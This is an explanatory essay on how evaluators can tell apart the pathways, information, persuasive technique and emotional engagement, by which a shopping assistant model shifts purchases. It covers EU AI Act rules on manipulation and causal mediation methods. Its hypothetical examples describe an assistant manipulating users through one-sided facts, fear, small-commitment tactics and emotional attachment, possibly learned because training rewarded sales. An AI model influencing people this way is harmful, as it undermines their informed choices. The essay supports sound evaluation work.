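# Measuring through which pathways a deployed AI model changes user behavior

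## What does it mean to ask how a model changed someone's behavior?

People sometimes act differently after talking with an AI model, for example by buying a product, booking a medical appointment, or signing a petition. Companies and outside researchers measure these changes, partly to learn whether a product works and partly because a model that influences very many people could do harm. Most of these measurements show how much behavior changed. It is harder to find out how the change came about: whether the user learned something from the model, gave in to skillful pressure, or acted on a feeling the conversation stirred up.

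Influence here means the total change a model causes in a user's beliefs or behavior. A pathway is one chain of causes that contributes to this change. It starts with the model's conduct, runs through something in the conversation or in the user, and ends in what the user does.

### One assistant, two versions

In a hypothetical example, an online store replaces the model behind its customer question-answering assistant with a new version. Among users who asked the assistant about a magnesium supplement, the share who bought it within a week rose from 8% under the old version to 11% under the new one.

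The model version is the treatment, meaning the thing an experimenter varies, and the purchase is the outcome, meaning the thing the experimenter measures afterward. The figures alone do not show that the new version produced the three extra buyers per hundred. The store may have made the switch at New Year, when many people resolve to look after their health and would have bought more magnesium whichever version they used. To isolate the new version's effect, the store needs to know what the same users would have done in the same week with the old version. Nobody can observe this, because each user met only one version. That missing alternative is the comparison, and an effect is always relative to some comparison. The new version might have a quite different effect when compared with a printed leaflet or no assistant at all.

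Random assignment avoids this problem. Whenever a user opens a conversation with a question about the supplement, software sends the question to one of the two versions at random, with equal probability. The two groups of users then differ only by chance in their New Year's resolutions, sleep, income and other characteristics, so we can use the behavior of those who got the old version to estimate what the others would have done with it. The total effect is the average difference in outcome between one version of the treatment and another, through all pathways combined. If 8 percent of one group buy the supplement and 11 percent of the other do, the total effect is 3 percentage points.

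Users must ask the question before the coin toss assigns them a version, because otherwise the version can affect who gets counted. Suppose the new version often brings up supplements unprompted, and the store counts every user whose conversation mentioned magnesium. The new version's group would then include people who had never thought of buying magnesium, and the two groups would no longer be alike.

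The total effect is also an average. An effect of three points could mean that the new version won over three users in a hundred and put nobody off, or that it won over eight and put off five, say by mentioning a side effect. The store's sales figures would be the same in both cases.

### Three pathways that overlap

The information pathway covers influence through the factual claims and reasons, true or false, that the user takes from the model. For example, the new version might describe a trial in which people low in magnesium slept better after taking it, and a user who sleeps badly might conclude that magnesium would help them too.

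Persuasive technique covers ways of pressing a case beyond the facts conveyed, such as framing, selective emphasis, and asking for a small commitment first. For example, the assistant gets the user to agree that sleep deserves some attention this week, and only then mentions the bottle.

Emotional engagement is influence through feelings the model arouses or through the user's attachment to it. A user may buy a product because the assistant has made her worried, or because she has chatted with it every evening for months and turning down its suggestion feels unkind.

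These definitions overlap because they refer to different points in the causal chain. A technique is something the model does, a feeling is something that happens in the user, and information involves both, because the model makes a claim and the user accepts it. One purchase can therefore meet two or all three definitions, so they don't divide the total effect into separate parts.

Researchers often describe the clear cases at either end of the range of ways a model can influence someone, but the cases in between are harder to classify. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on manipulative tactics in language models, contrasts emotional framing, which can work through "affective or peripheral cues rather than the merits of an argument", with influence through reasons that a person can consciously evaluate.

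A true but one-sided list of facts can influence a user through both the information and persuasion pathways. For example, an assistant might give five accurate points in favor of magnesium and leave out two trials that found no benefit. The user's resulting beliefs about the supplement are true and lead her to buy it, so the influence belongs to the information pathway. It also belongs to the persuasion pathway, because selective emphasis is a persuasive technique. An experimenter can't remove the selection without adding the missing trials, which changes the information. It is probably sensible to compare the one-sided list with a fuller one and call the difference the effect of selection, while acknowledging that this effect works through the user's beliefs. An evaluator could also reasonably call the difference an effect of information, but must choose between the labels before seeing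 the results.

A frightening fact raises a different difficulty. The assistant correctly mentions that severe magnesium deficiency can disturb the rhythm of the heart, and the user is alarmed and buys the supplement. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts a model that gives facts for a well-informed health decision with one that uses fear to push the user into an ill-informed one. The post announced a Google DeepMind study that tracked, among other things, which dietary supplements people preferred. The assistant's sentence about the heart does some of both. In principle, if the user would still have bought the supplement after taking in the same fact calmly, the fear made no difference to the purchase. In practice, it is hard to convey the same fact without the fear. The assistant could give the risk as a dry statistic, but that might also leave her with a weaker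 grasp of how serious the condition is, because some alarm is part of understanding a danger.

In the last case, a warm tone makes the user read more facts, so the feeling comes before the information. Suppose the store could build all four combinations of tone and content and found the following results, again with invented numbers.

| Buyers per 100 users | Reply without the trial facts | Reply with the trial facts |
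|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 8 | 9 |
| Warm tone | 8 | 11 |

The old version is neutral and omits the facts, the new version is warm and includes them, and the total effect is 3 points, as before. Removing only the warmth from the new version lowers purchases by 2 points, and removing only the facts lowers them by 3. These losses add up to 5 points, more than the total effect. Adding only warmth to the old version doesn't change purchases, and adding only the facts raises them by 1 point, which leaves 2 of the 3 points unexplained.

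The arithmetic is correct. In this example, warmth increases magnesium sales only by keeping people reading, and most of the effect of the facts depends on people reading them. So even with perfect data, there is no single answer to what share of the effect was emotional until the person asking specifies which version to start from and what else to hold fixed.

Information can also increase emotional engagement, which can then make the user more receptive to further information later in a long conversation. For example, an accurate answer about magnesium may leave her trusting the assistant, perhaps even fond of it, and she may examine its next recommendation less carefully.

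### Two meanings of "persuasion"

In this field, "persuasion" can mean the whole effect of a conversation or one part of it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) uses the word for the whole effect on attitudes and behavior, and treats information as one possible driver of persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), the paper behind King's post, also uses it broadly, for any form of influence directed at changing a person's belief or behavior. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) uses it more narrowly, for a stock of rhetorical devices, when it describes the purpose of a dataset of about 10,000 memes as "persuasion-technique detection". The word has the same narrow meaning when someone asks whether a user was informed or merely persuaded. The claim that persuasion explains the extra magnesium sales is therefore informative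 only if "persuasion" is meant narrowly.

The papers also disagree about what "manipulation" means. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* defines it as a subset of persuasion that compromises a person's reasoning. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* treats manipulation and persuasion as overlapping, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits vulnerabilities in beliefs, desires or emotions. None of these definitions matches the division between pathways. Deception is the clearest example. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* classes it as a special case of harmful manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs, but a false belief about a supplement works through the information pathway just as a true one does. Influence can therefore be "informational" and still be harmful.

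### Why the pathway matters when the total effect is known

The store already knows that the new version of its assistant sells more magnesium. Whether that is an improvement depends on the pathway. If the extra buyers slept badly, read an accurate account of a relevant trial and decided for themselves, the new version is arguably a better assistant than the old one. If they bought because the assistant had hinted that it would worry about them otherwise, the same 3-point increase looks like a defect.

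People usually treat these cases differently because evidence leaves the decision with the user. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* defines rational persuasion as influence in which a person changes her mind only if she finds the evidence convincing after examining it herself. She can still reason carefully and make a bad purchase. King includes a good result in the definition, describing rational persuasion as the use of facts to help people make choices in their own interest. The manipulation paper leaves open when rational persuasion may cause harm, which seems better for measurement because it separates how the influence worked from how things turned out.

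The pathway also affects what a developer should change. If the new version misreports the trial, the developer should correct the facts and can keep the tone. If the sales come from the small-commitment routine, the developer has to find out why the model uses it; perhaps training rewarded conversations that ended in a purchase. If they come from attachment, correcting facts will not help much. A developer who knows only the total effect can restore the old version, which also discards the new version's good answers, or try changes without knowing which pathway to target. In the table above, deleting the trial facts returns sales to the old level and appears to fix the problem, but it removes the useful part of the reply and leaves the warm tone, which can amplify the effect of whatever the assistant discusses next.

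### Manipulation in EU law

Whether a practice is banned under European Union law also depends on the pathway. Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lists the banned practices. In the text published by the Council of the EU, point (a) covers AI systems that deploy "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". It must also lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone. Point (b) separately bans harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

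The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide point (a) into four conditions, all of which must hold. They also require a "plausible causal link" from the technique to the distorted behavior and from that behavior to the harm, which is a claim about a pathway. A randomized experiment can help with one part of that claim, that people made a decision they would not otherwise have made, but it gives only an average effect and cannot identify which buyers the new version swayed. It would show the same 3-point increase if every extra buyer had simply read an accurate summary. That would presumably count as what the guidelines call lawful persuasion, which, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), stays within the bounds of transparency and respect for individual autonomy.

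According to the act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, the ban covers techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. It could therefore apply even when a user knows she is attached to the assistant. The provider need not have intended harm. Lawful advertising does not in itself count as harmful manipulation, and the ban concerns important harms to health or finances. Persuading a user to buy a cheap and harmless bottle of magnesium would probably fall outside the ban, whatever the pathway. The ban could apply if she stopped taking prescribed heart medicine because the assistant had talked her into taking magnesium instead.

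The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Under the guidelines, the provider of a general-purpose chatbot should build in safeguards before release. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding, that the EU's Court of Justice has final authority, and that each case needs its own assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 in July 2026 to add bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, but did not change the wording on manipulation.

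A second instrument applies earlier, when a developer assesses a model's risks. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for providers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act's duties on systemic risk, according to its chairs' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Those duties took effect in stages, and *Transparency, copyright, security*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys, gives August 2025 and August 2026 as the main dates. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, providers following the code must always assess harmful manipulation and three other risks, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, and offensive cyber capabilities. Providers repeat the assessment, mitigating risks where necessary, until the risk is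 acceptable.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories also have to write scenarios of how each risk they identify could arise in real-world settings. A useful scenario for manipulation has to specify the pathway, including which users the model influences, what it does to influence them, and through which beliefs or feelings. A total effect of 3 points would be equally consistent with several such scenarios.

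## What does mediation analysis estimate?

Mediation analysis tries to divide a treatment's total effect on an outcome into an indirect effect, which passes through a chosen mediator, and a direct effect, which takes every other route. A mediator is a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome.

Suppose the online store builds a more talkative version of its assistant and tests it against the old one, again assigning users at random. This time 8% of users buy magnesium with the old version and 16% with the new one, so the total effect is 8 percentage points. The store also measures claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims the model makes per conversation, which averages 4 for the old version and 10 for the new one. The store wants to know how many of the 8 points come from the six extra claims.

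### The older regression method

For decades social scientists answered such questions with a method that the psychologists Baron and Kenny popularized in 1986. It relies on regression, a technique for estimating how much one quantity changes, on average, when another changes by one unit. The analyst first estimates how much the treatment changes the mediator, here by 6 claims. A second regression estimates how much purchases rise with each additional claim among users of the same version. If they rise by 0.5 points, the indirect effect is the product of the two coefficients, 6 × 0.5 = 3 points. The second regression also gives the direct effect, which is the difference in purchases between the versions when conversations contain the same number of claims, here 5 points. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect of 8 points also gives 3, and *Testing Mediators of Youth Intervention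 Outcomes Using Single‐Case Experimental Designs* notes that the two calculations always agree in linear models with no missing data.

The direct effect of 5 points covers everything about the new version except the number of claims. That includes its tone and any small-commitment routine, but also the quality of its facts. If the new version picks a trial that better fits the user's own sleep problem, the resulting sales count as direct, although they belong to the information pathway. The 5 points are therefore not an estimate of the effect of technique and emotion alone.

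The product is also correct only under fairly strict conditions. Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, list several besides the absence of confounders. Each claim must add the same amount to purchases, whether it is the second or the ninth and whichever version makes it. Users who hear more extra claims must also not be systematically more or less responsive to them. Suppose half the users hear 12 extra claims from the new version, but claims don't affect their purchases because they have already made up their minds. The other half hear no extra claims, though each one would have added 1 point to their purchases. On average, the new version adds 6 claims and a claim adds 0.5 points, so the product is 3 points even though the extra claims did not increase anyone's purchases.

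Nguyen and colleagues also object that the older method defines an indirect effect only through its equations. If the equations describe the users badly, it is unclear what the product was supposed to measure. The method is still popular. Fewer than 4% of the mediation studies they reviewed from leading psychology and psychiatry journals between 2013 and 2018 used the newer approach, which defines the effect first and then chooses a statistical model.

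### Potential outcomes and three effects

The newer approach grew out of two papers: *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, by the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland (1992), and *Direct and Indirect Effects*, by the computer scientist Pearl (2013; first published in 2001). In *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis*, Imai, Keele and Tingley (2010) turned it into a general procedure with free software.

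Its notation describes what would happen to a user under different conditions. Let t be 1 for the new version and 0 for the old one. M(t) is the number of claims the user would hear from version t. Y(t, m) is her potential outcome, that is, whether she would buy the supplement if she used version t and heard m claims. Y(1, 10), for example, is her decision after hearing ten claims from the new version. If the conversation simply runs its course, she hears M(1) claims from the new version and her decision is Y(1, M(1)). The total effect is then

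Total effect = average of [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))] = 16 − 8 = 8 points.

To split the total effect, the analyst adds an in-between condition, Y(1, M(0)), in which the user talks with the new version but hears only as many claims as the old version would have made. In the store's case, 13% of users would buy under this condition. The new version's rate is 16%, and hearing six fewer claims, at 0.5 percentage points each, lowers it by 3 points.

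Natural indirect effect = average of [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] = 16 − 13 = 3 points.

The indirect effect is how much purchases would change if every user had the new version and only the number of claims changed, from the number the old version would have given each user to the number the new version gives them.

Natural direct effect = average of [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] = 13 − 8 = 5 points.

This is the change in purchases if users switched to the new version but each still heard as many claims as the old version would have made to them.

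Controlled direct effect at m = average of [Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)].

The controlled direct effect is the difference between the versions when every user hears the same fixed number of claims, m. If each claim adds 0.5 points under both versions, this effect is 5 points whatever value of m the store picks.

The controlled direct effect has no matching controlled indirect effect. Pearl explains that an experimenter can block the route through the claims by fixing their number, but can't fix any variable that would block the direct route and leave the route through the claims open.

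### Why the same effect splits in two ways

These figures agree with those from the regression method because a claim has the same effect under both versions, which may not be true in practice. Suppose a claim adds 0.5 points under the new version but 0.25 under the old one, perhaps because the new version's tone makes people read more carefully. The four possible combinations are then as follows.

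| Buyers per 100 users | With the old version's claims (4) | With the new version's claims (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 8 | 9.5 |
| New version | 13 | 16 |

An analyst can go from 8 to 16 by changing the version first and the claims second, which gives a direct effect of 5 and an indirect effect of 3. Changing the claims first gives an indirect effect of 1.5 and a direct effect of 6.5. Both splits add up to the total effect of 8, so the extra claims account for either 37.5% or about 19% of it, depending on the order. Nothing in the data makes one figure more correct than the other.

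The two answers differ by 1.5 points because the six extra claims are each worth 0.25 points more when the new version makes them. These sales need both the extra claims and the new version, so they don't belong to either alone. *Causal mediation analysis*, a recent overview, describes a finer breakdown into four parts that keeps such joint effects separate. If the rates above hold all the way down to zero claims, that overview's scheme gives the following:

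| Part of the 8-point total effect | Points |
|---|---|
| The new version's lead if neither version made any claims | 4 |
| The old version's usual 4 claims working better in the new version | 1 |
| Six extra claims at the old version's rate | 1.5 |
| The additional force of those six claims in the new version | 1.5 |

The last row counts as indirect in the 3 + 5 split and as direct in the 1.5 + 6.5 split. Sometimes the joint part is the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins have any effect alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the drug works.

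Nguyen and colleagues recommend choosing the split to suit the question. If an evaluator assumes a direct effect and asks whether the claims add to it, they suggest the split that changes the version first, here 3 + 5. If she assumes the claims have an effect and asks whether anything else contributes, they suggest 1.5 + 6.5. If she only wants to describe the effect, she should report both splits. Reporting both is probably the best default for a safety evaluation, since a developer could otherwise pick whichever split makes the model look more informative.

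Imai and colleagues computed both versions of the indirect effect for an experiment with 1,801 unemployed workers. Some attended workshops on job-search skills and the others got a booklet. The mediator was confidence in searching for a job, and the outcome was depression on a scale from one to five. The workshops lowered depression by an estimated 0.047 points in total. The indirect effect through confidence was 0.014 points in one version and 0.021 in the other, or about 30% and 45% of the total. The difference may be due to chance, because the study found little evidence that confidence affected depression differently in the two groups. Both percentages are unreliable because the total effect was itself statistically indistinguishable from zero.

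### Pathways that cancel out

A total effect near zero can hide two large effects that cancel out. Suppose the new version's extra claims raise purchases by 4 points, while its pushier tone lowers them by 4. The claims lead some users to buy and the tone annoys others enough that they don't, but total purchases are the same under both versions, so the store might conclude that the change influenced no one. A developer who fixed the tone would see purchases rise by 4 points.

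The early step-by-step form of Baron and Kenny's method would miss this cancellation. According to *Negative parenting behaviour as a mediator of the effects of telephone-assisted self-help*, that form required a statistically significant total effect before the analyst could claim mediation, but researchers have since generally dropped the requirement. Cancellation is also a practical concern for companies. In *The Identification and Estimation of Direct and Indirect Effects in A/B Tests*, Yin and Hong (2019) applied mediation analysis at the online marketplace Etsy partly because they suspected cancellation there.

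Cancellation also breaks the most popular summary of a mediation analysis, the "proportion mediated", which is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. With effects of +4 and −4, the total is zero and the proportion is undefined. If the tone lowered the outcome by 3 points instead of 4, the total would be 1 point and the proportion mediated by the claims would be 400%. If the tone lowered it by 5 points, the total would be −1 and the proportion would be −400%. Neither figure makes sense as a proportion, and a small change in the effect of tone moves the result from one to the other even though the effect through the claims stays at +4.

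Published studies contain milder versions of this. *The double-edged sword effect of AI technological disruption awareness* reports two opposing indirect effects as 26.8% and −25.5% of a total. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review, says that proportions below zero or above one have no meaningful interpretation, and that the measure is unstable in samples of fewer than 500 people and can look large even when the effects are trivial. The statistical software *manymome* computes the proportion only when all the effects have the same sign. It is better to report the indirect and direct effects in percentage points, with their margins of error.

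### The condition nobody can observe

Both natural effects depend on the in-between condition, Y(1, M(0)), which no user is ever in. Suppose a user hears 12 claims from the new version and would have heard 3 from the old one. Putting her in the in-between condition would require the new version to make exactly 3 claims. But she never spoke to the old version, so nobody knows that the number is 3.

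The randomly assigned users of the old version can stand in for her when estimating the total effect, but no users were in the in-between condition. The analyst therefore has to calculate the 13% in the example from assumptions. *Mediation misgivings* (Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose, 2014) describes the condition as a union of two "logically incompatible states". Statisticians call such quantities "cross-world" because they combine facts from two worlds that cannot both exist.

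Robins and Greenland showed that even a crossover trial, which gives every user both versions in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. The store might learn that the woman hears 3 claims from the old version and 12 from the new one, but it still would not have observed her hearing 3 claims from the new one.

With a language model, unlike a drug, the store can come close to creating the in-between condition for a single reply. It can send the user's opening question to the old version without showing her the reply, count the claims in that reply, and have the new version write one with the same number. This stops working in a longer conversation, because the user's second question depends on the first answer, and nobody knows what she would have asked the old version next.

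Another solution is to estimate different quantities, which Nguyen and colleagues call interventional effects. Instead of giving each user her own unknown number, an experiment would give her one drawn at random from those that similar users heard from the old version. A future experiment could in principle do this, but interventional effects do not generally add up to the total effect, so they describe what a changed model would do without fully explaining what the current one did.

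### Choosing the effect that answers the question

An evaluator needs the natural effects to explain how the observed 8-point difference arose, because they divide the total effect. Predicting what would happen without some part of the model's conduct usually requires a controlled direct effect. Suppose a regulator is considering a ban on health claims by shopping assistants. With the unequal rates above, 11% of users would buy from the new version under the ban and 7% from the old one. The controlled direct effect at zero claims is therefore 4 points, so the ban would remove half of the 8-point difference between the versions.

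*Previous antiretroviral drug use compromises standard first-line HIV therapy*, a medical study, calls this share the "proportion eliminated" and reports it alongside the proportion mediated. In the store's case, the proportion eliminated is 50%, while the proportion mediated is 37.5% or 19%. An evaluator who used the 19% to forecast the rule's effect would underestimate it by more than half.

The question also has to specify which version's behavior changes. If the store removed the claims only from the new version, the comparison would be 11% against 8%, and 3 points of the difference would remain. Nguyen and colleagues advise researchers to start from the two conditions they want to compare rather than from a standard list of effects, which seems right for evaluations of AI models too.

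Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect does not generally give an indirect effect. In *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates*, Kaufman, MacLehose and Kaufman (2004) constructed a population with no confounding and a total effect of 47 percentage points. The controlled direct effect was 10 points if nobody had the mediator and 57 points if everybody did. Subtraction therefore gave an indirect effect of either 37 or minus 10 points, and the old product method gave 10. The paper's own definitions of an indirect effect gave 16 and 3 points, which differ from all three results.

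Researchers disagree about whether natural effects have any practical use. Naimi and colleagues argue that these effects can't guide policy, because no policy can give each person the mediator value they would have had under a different treatment. In their example, hormone therapy brings women under closer medical supervision, so they get more mammograms and more breast cancers are detected. A health service can offer mammograms to a defined group of women, but it can't arrange for untreated women to have exactly the mammograms they would have had under treatment.

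Pearl gives a contrasting example. A drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin alters how well the drug works. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches. To find out, the manufacturer needs the natural direct effect, which is the drug's effect when each patient takes as much aspirin as she would have taken without the drug. Fixing everyone's aspirin at one dose would not answer the question, because people would still take aspirin for other reasons and in differing amounts.

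The disagreement matters less when the treatment can be split into separate components. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) describes a hypothetical nicotine-free cigarette. If nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and nothing else in the cigarette affects blood pressure, then people who smoke the new cigarette have a smoker's exposure to everything else and a nonsmoker's blood pressure. Their heart attack rate is the average of Y(1, M(0)), and a researcher could measure it. Naimi and colleagues point out more generally that once a model includes such a component as a separate variable, the natural direct effect becomes a controlled direct effect with that variable held at a set level. For the cigarette, both would equal the effect of smoking with nicotine fixed at zero.

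The store could try to build the equivalent of that cigarette by giving the new version the old version's instructions on how many facts to include. This would work only if those instructions affected purchases solely through the number of claims, and if nothing else in the new version changed that number. A friendlier tone could easily violate the second condition, because users who enjoy the conversation ask more questions and so hear more claims.

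## Why is randomizing the model not enough to identify the pathways?

The store randomized which version of the assistant each user got, but not how many claims she heard, which depends partly on the user. Someone keen on magnesium asks more questions and so hears more claims, and she is also more likely to buy the supplement whatever the assistant tells her. Keenness is therefore a confounder, a variable that affects two others and makes them correlated even if neither causes the other.

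Suppose that half the users are keen, and that both versions make four more claims to keen users than to the rest.

| | Claims heard | Buyers per 100 users |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, other users | 2 | 7 |
| Old version, keen users | 6 | 9 |
| New version, other users | 8 | 15 |
| New version, keen users | 12 | 17 |

The two versions still average 4 and 10 claims, and 8% and 16% of their users still buy. Within each version, users who heard four more claims were 2 percentage points more likely to buy, or 0.5 points per claim, which gives an estimated indirect effect of 6 × 0.5 = 3 points. But suppose each claim adds only 0.2 points. Four extra claims then explain 0.8 of the 2 points, and keenness explains the other 1.2. The true indirect effect is 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 points, which is 15% of the total effect rather than 37.5%.

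If the store never recorded keenness, it can't detect the error from its data. The table would look the same whether each claim added 0.5 points and keenness added nothing, or claims added nothing and keenness added 2 points. Data from more users would only shrink the margin of error around the wrong number. This is a failure of identification, which concerns whether, and under which assumptions, a quantity could be computed from unlimited data of the given kind.

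### The assumption in two parts

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, proved that an assumption called sequential ignorability is enough to identify the natural direct and indirect effects. It has two parts:

1. Among users with the same background data, the version is as good as randomly assigned.
2. Among users with the same version and the same background data, the number of claims is also as good as randomly assigned.

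In the notation of potential outcomes, the second part means that among these users, the number of claims a user hears, M(t), is independent of Y(t′, m), her decision after m claims from either version. The background data must date from before the treatment, and every relevant number of claims must occur under both versions. In the table above, no user of the new version hears as few as four claims, so the store would have to assume that the effect of a claim stays the same below eight claims.

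The coin toss guarantees the first part. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) points out that no experiment can guarantee the second part in the same way. The store could also randomize the number of claims, but it could not then observe how many claims each version makes without intervention, which is one of the two components of the indirect effect.

Background data can make the second part more believable. If the store asks users before the chat how likely they are to buy magnesium, it can compare users who gave the same answer. It still won't know who slept badly last night or whose sister recommended the supplement. Causation can also run backward. A user who has already decided to buy may ask about doses, and the answers add claims to her conversation.

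### When one mediator changes another

The new version can also create a confounder during the conversation. If it is warmer, it may build more rapport with users, which may lead them to chat for longer and so hear more claims. Some may also buy because they like the assistant. Rapport then confounds the effect of claims on purchases.

If the store leaves rapport out of its regression, it attributes some of the effect of rapport to the claims. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that this bias affects virtually every published mediation analysis, because the mediator researchers study usually correlates with others they left out. But including rapport causes a different problem, because some sales happen when rapport lengthens the chat and the longer chat contains more claims. These sales belong to the indirect effect through claims, and adjusting for a variable like rapport removes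 them, as *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains.

A better statistical adjustment would not solve this, as a simplified example shows. Suppose 40% of users warm to the old version and 60% to the new one. Those who warm to their version have a long chat with many claims, and the others have a short chat with few. Under the old version, 8% buy regardless of whether they warm to it or how many claims they hear. Under the new version, 20% buy if they both warm to it and hear many claims, and 10% buy otherwise, so 16% buy overall and the total effect is again 8 percentage points. Suppose the store somehow knows all these figures.

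Randomizing the model still isn't enough to compute how many users would buy if the new version made the same number of claims as the old one. The answer depends on whether the same people come to like both versions.

| Who warms to the old version? | Buyers per 100 in the in-between condition | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people who also warm to the new one | 14 | 2 points | 6 points |
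| Only people who don't warm to the new one | 10 | 6 points | 2 points |

In the first case, 40% of users warm to the new version and hear many claims, so they buy at the 20% rate and everyone else buys at the 10% rate. In the second case, nobody does both, so everyone buys at the 10% rate. The claims account for either a quarter or three quarters of the total effect, depending on the case. Both cases fit the store's data perfectly because each user used only one version.

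Statisticians call a variable like rapport a "recanting witness". The analyst needs each user's rapport with the new version to predict purchases in the in-between condition, and her rapport with the old version to predict her claims. The analyst can learn from the data how common each is, but not how often they occur together.

### Drawing the number of claims at random

Interventional effects, which use randomly drawn numbers of claims, avoid this problem because the analyst doesn't need to know who would have come to like both versions.

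In the example, suppose users of the new version get draws from the old version's chats, of which 40% contain many claims. Then 24% of users (40% of the 60% who warm to the new version) buy at the 20% rate and the rest buy at the 10% rate, so the average is 12.4%. If the draws come from the new version's own chats, the average is 13.6%. The interventional indirect effect is the difference, 1.2 points. The interventional direct effect is 12.4 − 8 = 4.4 points.

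These add up to 5.6 points, but the new version raised purchases by 8. The other 2.4 points are missing because, in real conversations, the users who warm to the assistant also hear many claims, and random draws break that link. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding* (2026) uses interventional effects despite this gap, partly because their meaning stays clear even when nobody measured the confounder. According to *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (2026), interventional and natural effects sometimes coincide, notably when the mediator has the same effect at every level of the confounder. In the store's case, claims would have to be as persuasive without rapport as with it.

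A more basic objection comes from Miles (2022), who proposes in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* that any measure of an indirect effect should be zero when no individual has one. The interventional effect can fail this test when the people who hear extra claims are not the people whom claims sway, as in the earlier example of users who had already made up their minds. In Miles's counterexample, which has this structure, the interventional indirect effect can come close to 25 percentage points in either direction.

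VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, whom Miles quotes, had already argued that this could happen only in "extremely unusual settings". Miles answers that ruling out such settings requires a further assumption, and that even then the measure can have the wrong sign. Complete separation between the two groups seems unlikely among a store's customers, but partial separation is easier to imagine, since people who have already decided to buy may be the ones who ask the most questions.

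An evaluator can also estimate a narrower part of the effect, the part due only to claims that the new version adds for reasons other than rapport. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) reviews how to identify this part when researchers have measured the variable that plays the role of rapport. It excludes sales that came from warmth lengthening the chat, which may be the sales that most concern a safety evaluator.

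### How wrong would the assumption have to be?

*Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (Bullock, Green and Ha, 2010) argues that mediation analyses of nonexperimental data are likely to be biased, and that even experiments can't overcome certain problems that arise mainly in mediation analysis. Bullock and Green later objected in *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* that psychologists still routinely regress outcomes on treatments and mediators, although statisticians have criticized the practice for decades. They recommend an approach based on experimental design, which they call implicit-mediation analysis.

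Imai and colleagues agree that nobody can test sequential ignorability directly, but reply that an analyst can calculate how badly it would have to fail to change the conclusion. Their version of this calculation, called sensitivity analysis, uses one number, ρ (rho), based on the errors of the two regressions in the older method.

In the first regression, a user's error is the number of claims she heard above or below the average for her version. In the second, it is everything that made her more or less likely to buy, other than the version and the claims. ρ is the correlation between the two errors, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is positive if keen users hear more claims than average and also buy more than the version and the claims explain. Under sequential ignorability, ρ is zero.

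The store can't estimate ρ from its data. Fitting the second regression makes the calculated errors uncorrelated with the number of claims, whatever the true errors are like. So the analyst assumes a value for ρ, calculates the indirect effect, and repeats this for other values. The formula is

Indirect effect = a × (s₁ / s₂) × [r − ρ × √((1 − r²) / (1 − ρ²))].

Here a is the number of claims the new version adds. Among users of the same version, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of purchases and claims, and r is the correlation between them. If ρ is zero, the formula gives the ordinary estimate. The indirect effect is zero when ρ equals r and changes sign when ρ passes r.

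In the store's first table, r is only about 0.03, because whether a particular person buys magnesium is hard to predict from anything. A ρ of about 0.02 is enough to cut the indirect effect from 3 points to 1.2, and a ρ of about 0.03 removes it. Reporting only the 37.5% would hide how fragile the store's estimate is.

Other results are less sensitive to confounding. Imai and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally, which presented it either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. The public order report lowered tolerance for the Klan by an estimated 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, though the margin of error included zero. Under sequential ignorability, an estimated 0.51 of those points came from a stronger concern for public order. This indirect effect would keep its sign unless ρ were below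 −0.68. To bring ρ that low, a single confounder that explained equal shares of the remaining variation in concern and in tolerance would have to explain more than 68% of each and push them in opposite directions.

The most obvious confounder in that experiment is political ideology. Conservatives tend to care more about public order and sometimes have more sympathy for groups like the Klan, so ideology would probably make ρ positive and not change the sign of the result. The main benefit of sensitivity analysis is that critics and defenders can discuss a particular confounder and how strong it would need to be to change the result.

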